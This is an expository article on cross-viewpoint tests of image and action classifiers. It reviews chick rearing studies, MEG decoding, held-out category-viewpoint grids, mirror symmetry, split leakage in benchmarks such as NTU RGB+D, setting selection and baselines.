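# Cross-viewpoint tests of vision classifiers: what they show about the features a model relies on, and where they fail

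## What a cross-viewpoint test is and where it comes from

A cross-viewpoint test checks what an image classifier has learned by training it on images taken from one viewpoint and measuring its accuracy on images taken from another. The classifier should still recognise a category from the new viewpoint if it has learned the category itself, but not if it has learned only how the category looks from one side. Cognitive scientists have used this design on newborn animals and on recordings from human brains, and it needs little change to work on artificial vision systems.

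Suppose a classifier is trained to tell buses from trucks using only photographs taken from the front. Suppose it then gets 95% of new front-view photographs right, but only 60% of photographs taken from the side, where guessing would get 50%. The classifier evidently relied on something in the front view that the side view lacks or shows differently. Most of the difficulty in using the test comes from working out what that something was.

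The target concept is the property the classifier is meant to detect, such as vehicle type in this example or an action like drinking in other studies. Viewpoint is the direction from which the camera views the object, usually given as an angle around it (azimuth) and an angle above or below it (elevation). The side view is a held-out condition, meaning that the tester keeps it out of training and uses it only for testing. Same-view accuracy is accuracy on new images from a trained viewpoint (the 95% above), and cross-view accuracy is accuracy on images from a viewpoint absent from training (the 60%). In a grid with categories as rows and viewpoints as columns, each cell is a category-view combination, such as "bus from the side". The training set in this example fills the front column and leaves the side column empty.

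Held-out viewpoints are a demanding test because turning an object in depth changes its image in ways that no simple operation on the old image can reproduce. Shifting or enlarging a photograph of a bus keeps the same parts in the same arrangement, but turning the bus hides the grille and reveals a long row of windows. Soto and Wasserman, in *Promoting rotational-invariance in object recognition despite experience with only a single view*, describe the common assumption that recognizing objects across changes of size and across rotations in depth depends on different processes.

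### Four ways to score well on the trained view

A cue is any image feature that helps predict the label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the target concept. If all the buses in the training set come from one manufacturer, the badge on the grille is a shortcut. Red paint is also a shortcut if all the buses are red.

The badge is a view-bound cue, which predicts the label from the trained viewpoint but not from the side, where it isn't visible. The paint is a view-stable cue, which is outside the target concept but still predicts the label after the viewpoint changes. The classifier may instead have learned something about the target concept, either a feature of buses that holds from any side or one that is true of buses but only describes them head-on. There are therefore four possible explanations for the 95%.

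| What the classifier uses | In the bus example | Accuracy from the front | Accuracy from the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target concept, in a form that carries across views | Large windows with passenger seats behind them | High | High |
| The target concept, in a form tied to the trained view | The tall, flat face of a bus seen head-on | High | Low |
| A view-bound cue | The manufacturer's badge on the grille | High | Low |
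| A view-stable cue | Red paint | High | High |

A cross-viewpoint test can at best separate features that carry over to the new view from features that do not. On its own, it cannot show whether a classifier has learned the concept or a shortcut, although that is usually why someone runs it. For example, a classifier could score high on side views of buses because it recognises passenger windows or because it recognises red paint. It could score low because it has learned what the front of a bus looks like or because it relies on the badge.

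The test is more informative when the tester controls the other cues. If half the buses and half the trucks are red, paint color cannot raise either score, so a high side-view score is stronger evidence that the classifier has learned the concept. Real classifiers probably also combine cues. A score of 60% might come from a classifier that relies mostly on the badge and a little on the windows, or from one that has learned the front of a bus and can match parts of it to the side.

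Strictly, a response is invariant if it does not change with viewpoint, and tolerant if it changes little. Researchers use the words loosely. For example, Li and DiCarlo, in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, treat "invariance" as another name for tolerance. Most of the studies below have "invariant" in their titles, though they mostly measured tolerance.

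### Newborn chicks

This test is hard to run on animals or people because they have nearly always seen things like the test object from many sides before. Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, avoided this problem by raising chicks from hatching in chambers where the only object they could see was a single virtual one. Chicks suit this experiment because they walk on their first day and need no parent. They also imprint, meaning they become strongly attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. The experimenter can therefore tell what a chick recognises by watching where it goes, without training or rewards.

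Two opposite walls of the chamber were screens. For the first week, one screen at a time displayed the object, which turned back and forth through a 60° range of viewpoints every six seconds. In the second week, Wood put the imprinted object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other, and counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time beside the imprinted one. The imprinted object appeared in 12 viewpoint ranges, one familiar and 11 new. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study used 35 chicks and collected hundreds of trials from each.

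*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks in the experiment scored 79% on the familiar view (same-view accuracy) and 69% on the new ones (cross-view accuracy), where chance is 50%. The chicks kept about two thirds of their margin over chance on the new views, so their recognition was tolerant of the change but not strictly invariant.

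The result is unusual because the chicks had never seen the new views at all. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, describe the precautions for a follow-up experiment. They incubated the eggs in darkness, since light can pass through the shell, and moved the hatched chicks to the chambers in darkness. They also did all later care in the dark, using night-vision goggles. They fed the chicks grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape as an object does, and made the walls and floor matte to avoid stray light. Apart from the chick's views of its own wings and feet, the experimenters knew every object view it had ever had. This is rarely possible with human subjects or with networks trained on images from the web.

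A small weakness of this design is that each chick saw every test view repeatedly during the second week, so a view was new only the first time. Wood and Wood checked for learning during the tests and found none, since performance stayed flat over the seven test days. They also waited until the second week to begin testing because the sensitive period for imprinting has closed by then, and later exposure changes the chick's memory of the object it imprinted on very little.

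The chick test also differs from the bus example in what the learner gets. Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, define it formally. The chick receives a set of images X = {x₁, ..., xₖ}, all of one object. It then faces a pair (y⁺, y⁻), a view of that object and a view of an unfamiliar one, and has to choose the member of the pair that belongs with X. It has had no examples of the second object, so it cannot have learned which features tell the two apart. In their model the choice depends on similarity to memory:

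P(choose y⁺) = S₊^γ / (S₊^γ + S₋^γ)

Here S₊ and S₋ are the similarities of the two test objects to the remembered one, and γ sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference between them. To pass on a new view, a chick must remember the object in a way that makes the new view more similar to the memory than an unfamiliar object is. If raw image similarity were enough for this, we would learn little about recognition from the experiment.

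Wood and Wood designed their 2015 experiment to rule that out. They always showed the unfamiliar object in the pose the imprinted object had during the first week, so a chick that compared images point by point would tend to walk to the wrong screen. They confirmed this with two simple models, one that compared the brightness of pixels and one that imitated the edge-detecting cells of the primary visual cortex (V1). Each model picked the test animation that was closer to the training animation. Out of 54 conditions (27 viewpoint ranges for each of two objects), the chicks were right on 35, the pixel model on 11 and the V1-like model on 15. Both models scored well below chance.

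In the trials with the familiar view, the correct object was identical to the training animation, and the chicks still went to it. This rules out a preference for novelty as the explanation for their scores. Such a preference could have produced high scores overall, because the correct object usually looked less like the training images than the incorrect one did.

The rearing conditions were also much poorer than in 2013. Ten chicks saw just three still images of their object, 15° apart, changing once a second. They chose correctly on 59% of trials, and their scores did not fall as the rotation got larger. But with the familiar range left out, only five of the ten chicks were individually above chance. All ten had imprinted, since they stayed close to their object during rest periods when the other screen was blank, so the weaker chicks had formed an attachment to their object but did not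 show that they recognised it from a new side.

It is less certain how much of the object the successful chicks had learned. They did worse when the object was tilted so that less of it was visible, and the share of time they spent with it rose with the number of visible object pixels (a correlation of 0.41). Wood and Wood suggest that the tilt hid particular features that the chicks were using. They cite work in which adult rats trained on the same two objects relied on parts smaller than the whole. With only two objects to choose between, one distinctive part that stays visible from most angles may be enough to pass. Whether such a part belongs to the target concept or is a view-stable cue depends on how strictly one defines the concept. The answer does not affect the claim that chicks can recognise their object from new angles, but it matters a good deal to the claim that they have learned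 its whole three-dimensional shape.

The outcome depends on both the learner and the training images. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, repeated the 60° design with 11 chicks reared on a shaded object and 12 reared on a line drawing of it. The first group succeeded, but the second stayed at chance overall after more than 100 hours with the drawing and did worse than the first on every viewpoint range, including the familiar one. Recognition had mostly failed to develop in the second group, and results from the new views alone could not distinguish this from an inability to cope with a change of viewpoint.

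### From a choice to a linear readout

A chick shows what it recognises by walking to a screen. Networks trained without labels and brain recordings provide no such behaviour, so researchers add a linear readout, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features or the recorded signals without changing them. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Pandey and colleagues write that the readout gives the network no new information and measures where different images already lie in its feature space. If a readout trained on front views also works on side views, the features must place the two views of an object on the same side of the threshold.

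To test networks in this way, Lee and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chick chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a moving agent would see there, and trained each network on images of one object from one viewpoint range. Then they trained a readout to separate the two objects using one viewpoint range of each, and tested it on the other 11. Networks trained with contrastive methods, which teach a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, did about as well as the chicks.

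When a test uses a readout, though, the network and the readout are trained separately, so a view can be new to one and old to the other. Lee, Pak and Wood trained their networks on images from all 12 viewpoint ranges of both objects. This was reasonable for modelling chick behaviour, but it meant that no test view was new to the network. Even where the network itself was trained on a narrow set of images, the readout had labelled examples of both objects, which the chicks never got. A readout can also do fairly well with features that no training has shaped. Pandey and colleagues attached one to a 34-layer network with random weights, trained the readout on 11 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth, where it reached 76.1%.

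### Human actions in brain recordings

The same design can test what information a human brain carries. In *Fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system*, Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio (2016) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which sensors around the head record the brain's weak magnetic fields with millisecond resolution. Their target concept was an action, such as running or drinking. They wanted to know how soon after a video starts the brain signal distinguishes one action from another, and whether the same signal does so when the viewer sees the action from another side.

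Isik and colleagues first filmed five actors running, walking, jumping, eating and drinking. They recorded each action from five viewpoints (0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180° from the front) and cut the footage into 3,250 two-second clips. Nearly every choice in the filming removed a cue that could have revealed the action. The actors performed on a treadmill, so runners stayed in the frame just as drinkers did. The researchers changed the viewpoint by turning the treadmill rather than moving the camera, which kept the background the same across views and actions. Every actor performed every action and held a water bottle and an apple in every clip, so a face, shirt or held object did not predict the action.

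If the bottle had appeared only in the drinking clips, a readout could have learned to detect the bottle instead of the drinking. A bottle is visible from both the front and the side, so the readout would still have scored high when the viewpoint changed, and the change alone would not have exposed its reliance on this view-stable cue. Isik and colleagues prevented this by filming the clips so that the bottle did not help identify the action from any viewpoint.

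In the main experiment, eight people watched clips from two of the five viewpoints, 0° and 90°, while the scanner recorded. The analysis cut the signal into overlapping 100 ms windows, each starting 10 ms after the last. For each window, the readout averaged the training recordings for each action into a typical pattern, then gave a test recording the label of the action whose pattern it matched best. In the same-view case, the training and test recordings came from different showings of clips at one viewpoint. In the cross-view case, the readout was trained on recordings from one viewpoint and tested on recordings from the other. With five actions, chance accuracy was 20%.

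By about 200 ms after the video began, or about six frames in, the readout could distinguish the actions better than chance, and it did so as early across views as within one view. In a supplementary analysis, five people watched all five viewpoints, and a readout trained on four viewpoints also worked on the fifth. The authors took this to mean that the brain seems to recognise an action from a particular side and work out a viewpoint-free version at the same time, rather than one after the other.

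The revised text of *A fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system* (Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio, 2016) reports ten viewers and slightly later times, 250 ms within a view and 230 ms across views, with no significant difference between them. In the abstract of the journal version, Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio (2017) say more cautiously that they were "unable to detect a difference" in timing. This wording is better because, with ten people and margins of error of tens of milliseconds, a short delay could have gone unnoticed.

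The times mark when the readout's accuracy first rose above what the same analysis gave with shuffled labels. That threshold is lower than the accuracy anyone would want from a working classifier, and decoding analyses can produce false positives. When Isik and colleagues trained readouts on pairs of actions, the readouts distinguished running from walking, but accuracy for eating versus drinking did not rise above chance, although the errors of the five-way readout showed some sign of that distinction. Eating and drinking are also the pair that a bottle in one set of clips would have made easiest to distinguish.

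Isik and colleagues ran several checks on the cues that remained. A model that responded only to local motion in the video could not recognise the actions across views. Eye movements could not explain the early signal either, since viewers' gaze did not differ between actions until after 600 ms. The most informative check used point-light figures, which show the motion of dots on the head, limbs and torso and almost nothing else. With these figures, the readout worked at 210 ms within a view but not until 300 ms across views, a significant difference. Isik and colleagues explain that decoding within a view needs little generalisation and can rely on low-level cues, while decoding across views cannot. The early signal from the point-light figures therefore probably depended on view-bound cues, which the change of view removed.

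The chick and MEG experiments both test on a held-out view, but only the chicks had no earlier experience of that view. Wood's chicks had never seen their object from the test angles, so a correct choice shows what the animal could do after seeing a narrow range of views. The people in the scanner had watched others walk and drink from every side all their lives, and the researchers had deliberately chosen familiar actions. The second viewpoint was new only to the decoder applied to their brain signals. The result therefore shows that an adult brain's signals for these actions generalize across a change of view, but not how much experience that generalization required. Isik and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they do not know how the finding would extend to an unfamiliar action. The same limit applies to any network whose earlier training included many views, possibly including the video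 models that Tacchetti, Isik and Poggio (2017) compared with human recordings in *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences*.

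## Choosing which views to hold out

A tester can divide a grid of categories and viewpoints into training and test images in several ways, and the choice strongly affects what the score means. The simplest split, used in the bus example, is to train on the front view and test on the side view. With more viewpoints available, the tester can train on all but one and test on the one left out, usually repeating this until each view has been left out once. The tester can also leave out single cells of the grid. For example, a classifier might train on buses from the front and trucks from both the front and the side, then be tested on buses from the side, having seen buses and side views in training but never a bus from the side.

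| Split | What training contains | What is new in the test | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view to another | Every category, from one view | The view, and any effect of turning an object | The learned features carry over between these two views |
| Leave one view out | Every category, from several views | The view | Features learned from several views carry over to one more |
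| Hold out combinations | Every category and every view, but not every pairing | The pairing | Features learned for a category carry over to a view that training included only for other categories |

Training on one view is the strictest split, since the training images never show how an object's appearance changes as it turns. Holding out combinations of class and view is milder, but unlike the other splits, it rules out a generally unfamiliar view as the sole cause of failure. If a classifier trained on many side-on trucks fails on side-on buses, the reason can't simply be that it had no side views in training.

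Adding training views does not always make the test easier. Nicora, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *The MoCA dataset, kinematic and multi-view visual streams of fine-grained cooking actions*, filmed one volunteer performing 20 actions, such as grating a carrot, from the front, from the side and from just above the head (an "egocentric" view). They tested a simple one-layer classifier and a deeper convolutional one, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Both used a video network that already had training on other data. In Goyal, Noceti and colleagues (2019), in *The role of ego vision in view-invariant action recognition*, same-view accuracy for these classifiers lies between 91% and 96%. Cross-view accuracy was much lower:

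| Training views | Test view | One-layer classifier | Convolutional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Front | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| Side and egocentric | Front | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| Front | Side | 66.3% | 61.7% |
| Front and egocentric | Side | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| Side | Egocentric | 47.4% | 50.6% |
| Front | Egocentric | 34.8% | 54.9% |
| Side and front | Egocentric | 46.0% | 61.7% |

Adding egocentric clips to the training set changed the scores on the front and side views by less than three points, and not always upward. The convolutional classifier gained 7 to 11 points on the egocentric view when its training set included both of the other views. Its scores also depended on the direction of transfer. It scored 50.6% when trained on the side view and tested on the egocentric view, but only 33.1% in the reverse direction.

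Goyal and colleagues found something similar in IXMAS, an older action dataset with one overhead camera. Their one-layer classifier scored 62.8% on the overhead view after training on the four other views, and 66.0% after training on one of them. A single average over all pairs of views would hide most of these differences, so a tester should report each pair separately.

### Filling in part of the grid

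Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) worked out the held-out-combination design in detail in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. They used a square grid, with as many viewpoints as categories, and set aside one cell in every row and column for testing. They built training sets from different numbers of the remaining cells, always taking the same number from each row and column. They kept the total number of training images fixed, so training sets with more combinations had fewer images of each.

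The Biased-Cars dataset contains 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models and varied paint, background, lighting and clutter. The cars appear from angles between front and side. The researchers divided these angles into five 18° bins, which gives 25 cells, one for each pairing of car model and bin. Each network trained on 3,400 images, or 340 per cell when the training set covered 10 cells and 170 when it covered 20.

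They also used iLab-2M, which contains two million photographs of toys on a turntable. They selected six categories (bus, car, helicopter, monster truck, plane and tank) and six horizontal angles, with 70,000 training images. Two further grids used handwritten digits, with the digit's position as the "viewpoint" in one and its size in the other.

All the networks started from random weights, so no earlier training could have supplied the missing combinations. The task was to identify both the category and the viewpoint. The "shared" design used one network for both, splitting only at the last layers, while the "separate" design used a different network for each.

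Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as the training set covered more of the grid, while accuracy on new images from the trained combinations fell somewhat. Separate networks beat shared ones by a wide margin on the held-out combinations, although shared networks were as good or slightly better on the trained ones. This held for five network architectures. A separate design with an eighth as many neurons as an enlarged shared one still did much better, so size does not explain the advantage of separate networks.

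These scores, shown in the main graphs, are the geometric mean of category accuracy and viewpoint accuracy, so they differ from cross-view accuracy as defined earlier. A network with 90% category accuracy and 40% viewpoint accuracy would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. Madan and colleagues also plot the two accuracies individually. Separate networks scored higher on both, but neither accuracy rose with every increase in diversity.

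A fuller grid also tends to contain trained views closer to the held-out ones, which alone could explain the gain. To check this, the researchers started with the cells nearest in angle to the held-out ones and added increasingly distant cells, and accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose. The trends also held for category recognition when they tested the car networks on entirely new viewpoints, from the side round to the back.

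In a partly filled grid, unlike the other splits, viewpoint itself becomes a cue to the category. Suppose two of the five car models appear in training from a given angle. A classifier that used only the angle could guess between those two and be right half the time on trained combinations. It would always be wrong on held-out combinations, because those models never appear in training from that angle. With four of the five models present, the same strategy is right only 25% of the time on trained combinations, barely better than the 20% from blind guessing.

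Part of the benefit of diversity may therefore come from making this shortcut less useful. The shortcut might also help explain why shared networks have trouble, since they must keep viewpoint information in the same layers they use for category. Madan and colleagues explain the difference more generally, saying that separate networks need not preserve features for both tasks. They also write that an object's category and viewpoint cannot predict each other, which is reasonable for cars in the street but does not hold in a training grid with empty cells.

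### Scoring single neurons

To see how some networks managed the held-out combinations, Madan and colleagues measured single neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. For each neuron they averaged its activity over the images in each cell of the grid and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The neuron's preferred category is the row with the highest total. If a is its average activity in that row and b its average activity in all the other rows, its selectivity for category is:

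S(category) = (a − b) / (a + b)

A neuron can be selective and still respond to its category from only one side. The invariance score therefore takes the highest and lowest activity within the preferred row:

I(view) = 1 − (highest − lowest)

Swapping rows and columns gives selectivity for viewpoint and invariance to category. A neuron counts as a category neuron if its selectivity for category is greater than its selectivity for viewpoint, and as a viewpoint neuron otherwise. For a category neuron, the specialisation score is the geometric mean of the two scores above:

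Γ = √(S(category) × I(view))

For a viewpoint neuron it is the geometric mean of the other two. Take an invented neuron with this grid:

| | Front | Diagonal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Truck | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Car | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The neuron's preferred category is bus, with an average activity of a = 0.9. The other six cells average b = 0.15, so S(category) = 0.75 / 1.05 = 0.71. Activity in the bus row ranges from 0.8 to 1.0, so I(view) = 0.8. The columns are nearly equal, so selectivity for viewpoint is only 0.06, and this is clearly a category neuron. Its specialisation score is √(0.71 × 0.8) = 0.76. A neuron that responds only to buses seen from the front would have 1 in the first cell and 0 everywhere else. Its selectivity would be the maximum of 1, but its invariance would be 0, so its specialisation score would also be 0.

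The median specialisation score in the last convolutional layer rose as training covered more of the grid, and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Invariance accounted for more of these differences than selectivity did. The scores followed the same pattern as the accuracies, but Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that a network could generalise in ways that can't be seen in any single neuron.

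A neuron can also get a high score by detecting a feature that only happens to accompany the category in every view, which is the main problem with cross-viewpoint testing. If every bus in the grid were red and nothing else were, a neuron that detected red paint would have a value of 1 in every bus cell and 0 in the others, giving it the maximum score of 1. Biased-Cars avoids this particular case by varying the paint color.

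### Eleven views for the readout, or one

Testing a network through a linear readout requires choosing training views for both the network and the readout. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, on simulated views of one object from the chick chamber. They then trained readouts to distinguish that object from a second one. Some readouts were trained on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested on the twelfth, while others were trained on one range and tested on the other 11. Both kinds had 11,000 training images, which kept the amount of data constant as the number of viewpoint ranges changed.

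With 11 training ranges the transformers matched or beat the chicks, and with one range they matched them. The result with one range is much stronger evidence about the network. A readout trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 ranges can pick out any features that distinguish the objects in views from nearly every side, and some of those ranges probably lie close to the one held out. Even a network with random weights did fairly well in this design. With one range, the readout trained on the same range as the network, so the other 11 were new to both.

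The readout still had one advantage over the chicks, because it was trained on labelled images of the second object. To remove it, Pandey and colleagues ran a further test in which they replaced the readout with a decoder that learned to reconstruct images of only the first object. They counted a trial as correct if the reconstruction error was smaller for the familiar object than for the unfamiliar one. The model scored 62.1%, above chance but below the chicks' scores. This figure includes trials from the trained range.

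### How far away the new view is

The difficulty of a held-out view can depend on where all the trained views are, not just on the angle to the nearest one. In 1992 Bülthoff and Edelman tested people on computer-rendered objects that looked like bent wire. People learned each object from two viewpoints on one circle around it. The test views lay between those two (interpolation), beyond them on the same circle (extrapolation), or off the circle in a perpendicular direction (orthogonal views). People made the fewest errors on the views in between and the most on the orthogonal ones.

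Several theories of recognition were competing at the time, and Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, set out their predictions. If people stored a three-dimensional model and rotated it to fit the image, their accuracy could be the same from every angle. If they combined the coordinates of points in stored two-dimensional views, they should do equally well on every view that such combinations can produce, and badly on orthogonal ones. A third theory has the brain compare the new image with each stored view and add up the similarities. In a simplified form, with angle standing in for the difference between images, the response to a view v is:

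R(v) = Σ exp(−d(v, vᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance to stored view vᵢ, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. Suppose the stored views are at 0° and 60°, and σ is 30°. A view at 30° gets 0.61 from each of them, or 1.21 in total. A view at 90° is also 30° from its nearest stored view, but its total is only 0.62 because the other stored view is 90° away and adds little. This theory fits the advantage of interpolated views, and a similar effect is likely in any classifier that works partly by matching new images to old ones, so it makes sense to state whether a held-out view lies between trained views or outside them, and to test both if possible.

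The choice of objects affects how clearly a test shows the effect of viewpoint. When people have few objects to tell apart, they may recognise each by one distinctive part, as the chicks may have done. Bülthoff and colleagues warn that accuracy will then hardly depend on viewpoint, so they used objects with similar parts in different arrangements. Classifier tests can also use categories that share parts, such as buses and trucks, which both have wheels and windscreens.

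### Mirror-image views

For objects with matching left and right halves, the angle between two views can be a misleading measure of how different they look. Views of a car from 60° to the left and 60° to the right are 120° apart, but under even lighting they are nearly mirror images. Convolutional networks often respond to such pairs in nearly the same way.

In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks treat mirrored views alike. They used 225 objects in nine categories, each rendered from nine angles between left and right profile. For each layer of a network, they tabulated how much its responses differed between every pair of views. They then correlated this table with a copy in which each view was swapped with its mirror image. A value near 1 means the layer distinguishes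 between views but treats mirrored views alike. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the correlation for faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onward.

Training on symmetric categories leads the convolutional layers to respond to a mirrored image with a mirrored pattern of activity. That is, f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), where f is the network up to that layer and g is the mirror flip. The next layer pools activity across the whole image, which discards most of the information about where each feature was. If h is the pooling, then h(g(z)) = h(z) for any pattern z, so h(f(g(x))) = h(f(x)), which means the mirrored image and the original produce the same response after pooling.

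The training task matters as well as the architecture. Farzmahdi and colleagues trained one network on photographs of house numbers, flipping half the digits but keeping their labels, so a backward 7 was still labeled 7. The network developed the mirror effect even for faces, which were not in its training data. When they gave the flipped digits separate labels, the effect stayed weak. A vision transformer they tested did not show the mirror effect.

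Mirrored views are therefore a poor choice to hold out, although these measurements are of similarity between responses, not of accuracy. A convolutional network trained on left profiles may do well on right profiles without having learned anything about how objects look when they turn. Many training programs also flip images at random for variety, which puts the mirrored views into the training set. For a symmetric object, the tester should count the mirror image of each trained view as trained too. Cars and boats need further care because their front and back halves are also roughly alike.

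### Separating objects, people and recordings

A view can be new while nearly everything else in the test image is familiar. If the same bus appears from the front in training and from the side in the test, the classifier may recognise that particular bus by a dent or an advertisement visible from both angles. To rule this out, the tester has to put all images of the same object in the same set, either training or test. In a test of action recognition, all recordings of the same person have to be kept together in the same way.

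In Biased-Cars, each category is a single car model, so the results concern new views of a known shape, not new members of a category. iLab-2M has several toys per category, but Madan and colleagues describe splitting the data by combinations of category and viewpoint, not by individual toy. The same toy bus could probably appear in training from one angle and in the test from another.

The problem is clearest in NTU RGB+D, a widely used benchmark for recognising human actions. Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues (2016) recorded 40 people performing 60 actions, using three depth cameras that filmed simultaneously from different horizontal angles. People performed each action twice, once facing the left camera and once facing the right. The middle camera therefore always filmed them from 45°, while the other two recorded front and side views. The cross-view test trains on the front and side views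 and tests on the 45° views. The cross-subject test trains on 20 people and tests on the other 20.

Their best network, which worked from the positions of 25 body joints, scored about 63% on new people and about 70% on the held-out camera. This difference doesn't show that a new viewpoint is easier to handle than a new person, because the training set contains two other recordings of the performance in each of the 18,960 cross-view test clips, filmed at the same moment by the other two cameras. The clothes and the timing of every movement are therefore the same. The network also used three-dimensional joint positions, so a test clip was roughly a rotated copy of a training clip, apart from errors in locating the joints. The held-out 45° views also lie between the front and side views used in training, so the test only measures interpolation between viewpoints.

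The benchmark was still of some use for comparing methods, and later work such as *Viewpoint Invariant Action Recognition using RGB-D Videos* (2017) followed the same protocol. But a high cross-view score on it is weak evidence that a classifier would recognise a new performance from a new angle.

The larger successor, *NTU RGB+D 120* (2019), replaces the cross-view test with a cross-setup test. Its 32 setups vary in camera height and distance, with 16 used for training and 16 for testing. This should keep simultaneous recordings in the same half, since the cameras filming a performance belong to one setup. But it is a weaker test of viewpoint, because the two halves can share the same horizontal angles. Setup 4 in the training half even has the same camera height and distance as setup 5 in the test half.

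A better split of the original data would change the person and the view together. Training on 20 people from the front and side cameras would use 26,880 clips, and testing on the other 20 people from the 45° camera would use 5,520. Testing those other 20 people from the front and side cameras as well would measure how much the score drops when only the person changes. Any further drop on the 45° camera would measure the added effect of changing the view.

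The MoCA cooking videos also come from synchronised cameras, but Nicora and colleagues recorded the training and test sequences in separate sessions, so no performance appears in both sets. However, they filmed only one volunteer, so the scores don't measure how well a classifier handles other people. The treadmill videos in the brain-recording study also avoid the simultaneous-camera problem, since each view shows a different performance.

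### Choosing settings without using the test view

Even with a clean split, the held-out view can influence the classifier through the tester's choice of training settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop training. If the tester tries 20 combinations of settings and keeps the one that does best on the held-out side view, that view has helped choose the classifier and is no longer fully held out.

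Some of the resulting gain is due to chance. With 500 test images and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. The best of 20 equally good settings would then score about 4 points above its true accuracy on average if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because they are all tested on the same images. A larger test set reduces this chance error, but it doesn't help when a setting really does suit the side view and would not suit another new view as well.

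In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the same case for the wider problem of training on some kinds of images and testing on others. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers who use the test condition to choose them should say so. When they tuned all the methods with equal care, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as methods designed for the problem.

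Madan and colleagues increased the number of training images until accuracy on the held-out combinations levelled off, and chose when to stop training in a similar way. This probably has little effect on their comparisons, because every network on a given dataset was trained on the same number of images for the same length of time, but the accuracies may be somewhat too high. Their test on views from the side round to the back is a useful check, because they apparently didn't use those views to make either choice.

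Goyal and colleagues' classifiers used information from the test view in a less obvious way. They rescaled features using the average and spread of each batch of test clips, a form of batch normalisation. This uses no labels, but it adjusts the classifier to the new view, and the classifier might give a different answer for a clip tested on its own.

The alternative is to choose settings using new images from the trained views. Farzmahdi and colleagues did this when they trained their own networks, setting aside a tenth of the training images and using the rendered objects only afterwards. This keeps the test images from influencing the choice of settings, but it can select the wrong classifier. In the experiments by Madan and colleagues, shared networks did as well as separate ones or slightly better on trained combinations, but much worse on held-out ones. A researcher choosing between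 them by accuracy on the trained combinations could easily have picked the shared design, which generalised badly.

A third set of views avoids both problems. With six viewpoints, the tester can train on four, choose settings on the fifth, and use the sixth once, at the end. In a grid, the tester can choose settings on one group of held-out cells and test on another. The view used for choosing settings should be about as far from the training views as the test view is, or the tester will select for an easier problem. It also should not be the test view's mirror image. With only three views, as in MoCA, this leaves a single view for training, so it may be better to fix the settings in advance on a different dataset.

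## Setting baselines for the held-out view

The classifier in the bus example scored 60% on side views, where guessing would get 50%. How poor that score is depends on how hard side views are. If a classifier that works directly on pixel brightness also gets 60%, the network's extra processing hasn't improved its accuracy on them. If the same network gets only 63% after training on side views, the change of view lowered its accuracy by only 3 points. We can't distinguish these cases using same-view accuracy, because it is measured on front views, which may be easier.

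*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, reports results for a model trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The model scored 77.1% on new images from the regions in its training set and 49.6% on images from other regions. But some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to pick out. When the training set included images from the new regions, the score there rose only to 63.3%. About half of the 27.5-point drop was therefore probably due to harder images rather than unfamiliar regions.

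A tester needs two reference points to interpret a cross-view score. The floor is the score a classifier can get without being able to recognise the object from a new side. The ceiling is the score a classifier can get when its training data included that view.

### Chance, pixels and edges

The lowest baseline is chance accuracy, which is one divided by the number of categories when each category has the same number of test images. If the test set has 70 buses and 30 trucks, a classifier that always answers "bus" gets 70%. The tester should then either use 70% as the baseline or average the accuracies for the two categories, which brings the baseline back to 50%.

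Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, argued that chance is "far from a good baseline". They built a simple model of the edge-detecting cells in V1, with no mechanism for handling changes in position, size or pose. They ran it on Caltech101, then a standard test, which contains photographs in 102 categories. Chance was below 1%, and the best published systems had passed 60%. The simple model reached 61% with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30, about as well as those systems or better. When Pinto and colleagues rendered images of two categories, cars and planes, and varied the objects' position, size and pose, the same model's accuracy fell to chance, which was 50%.

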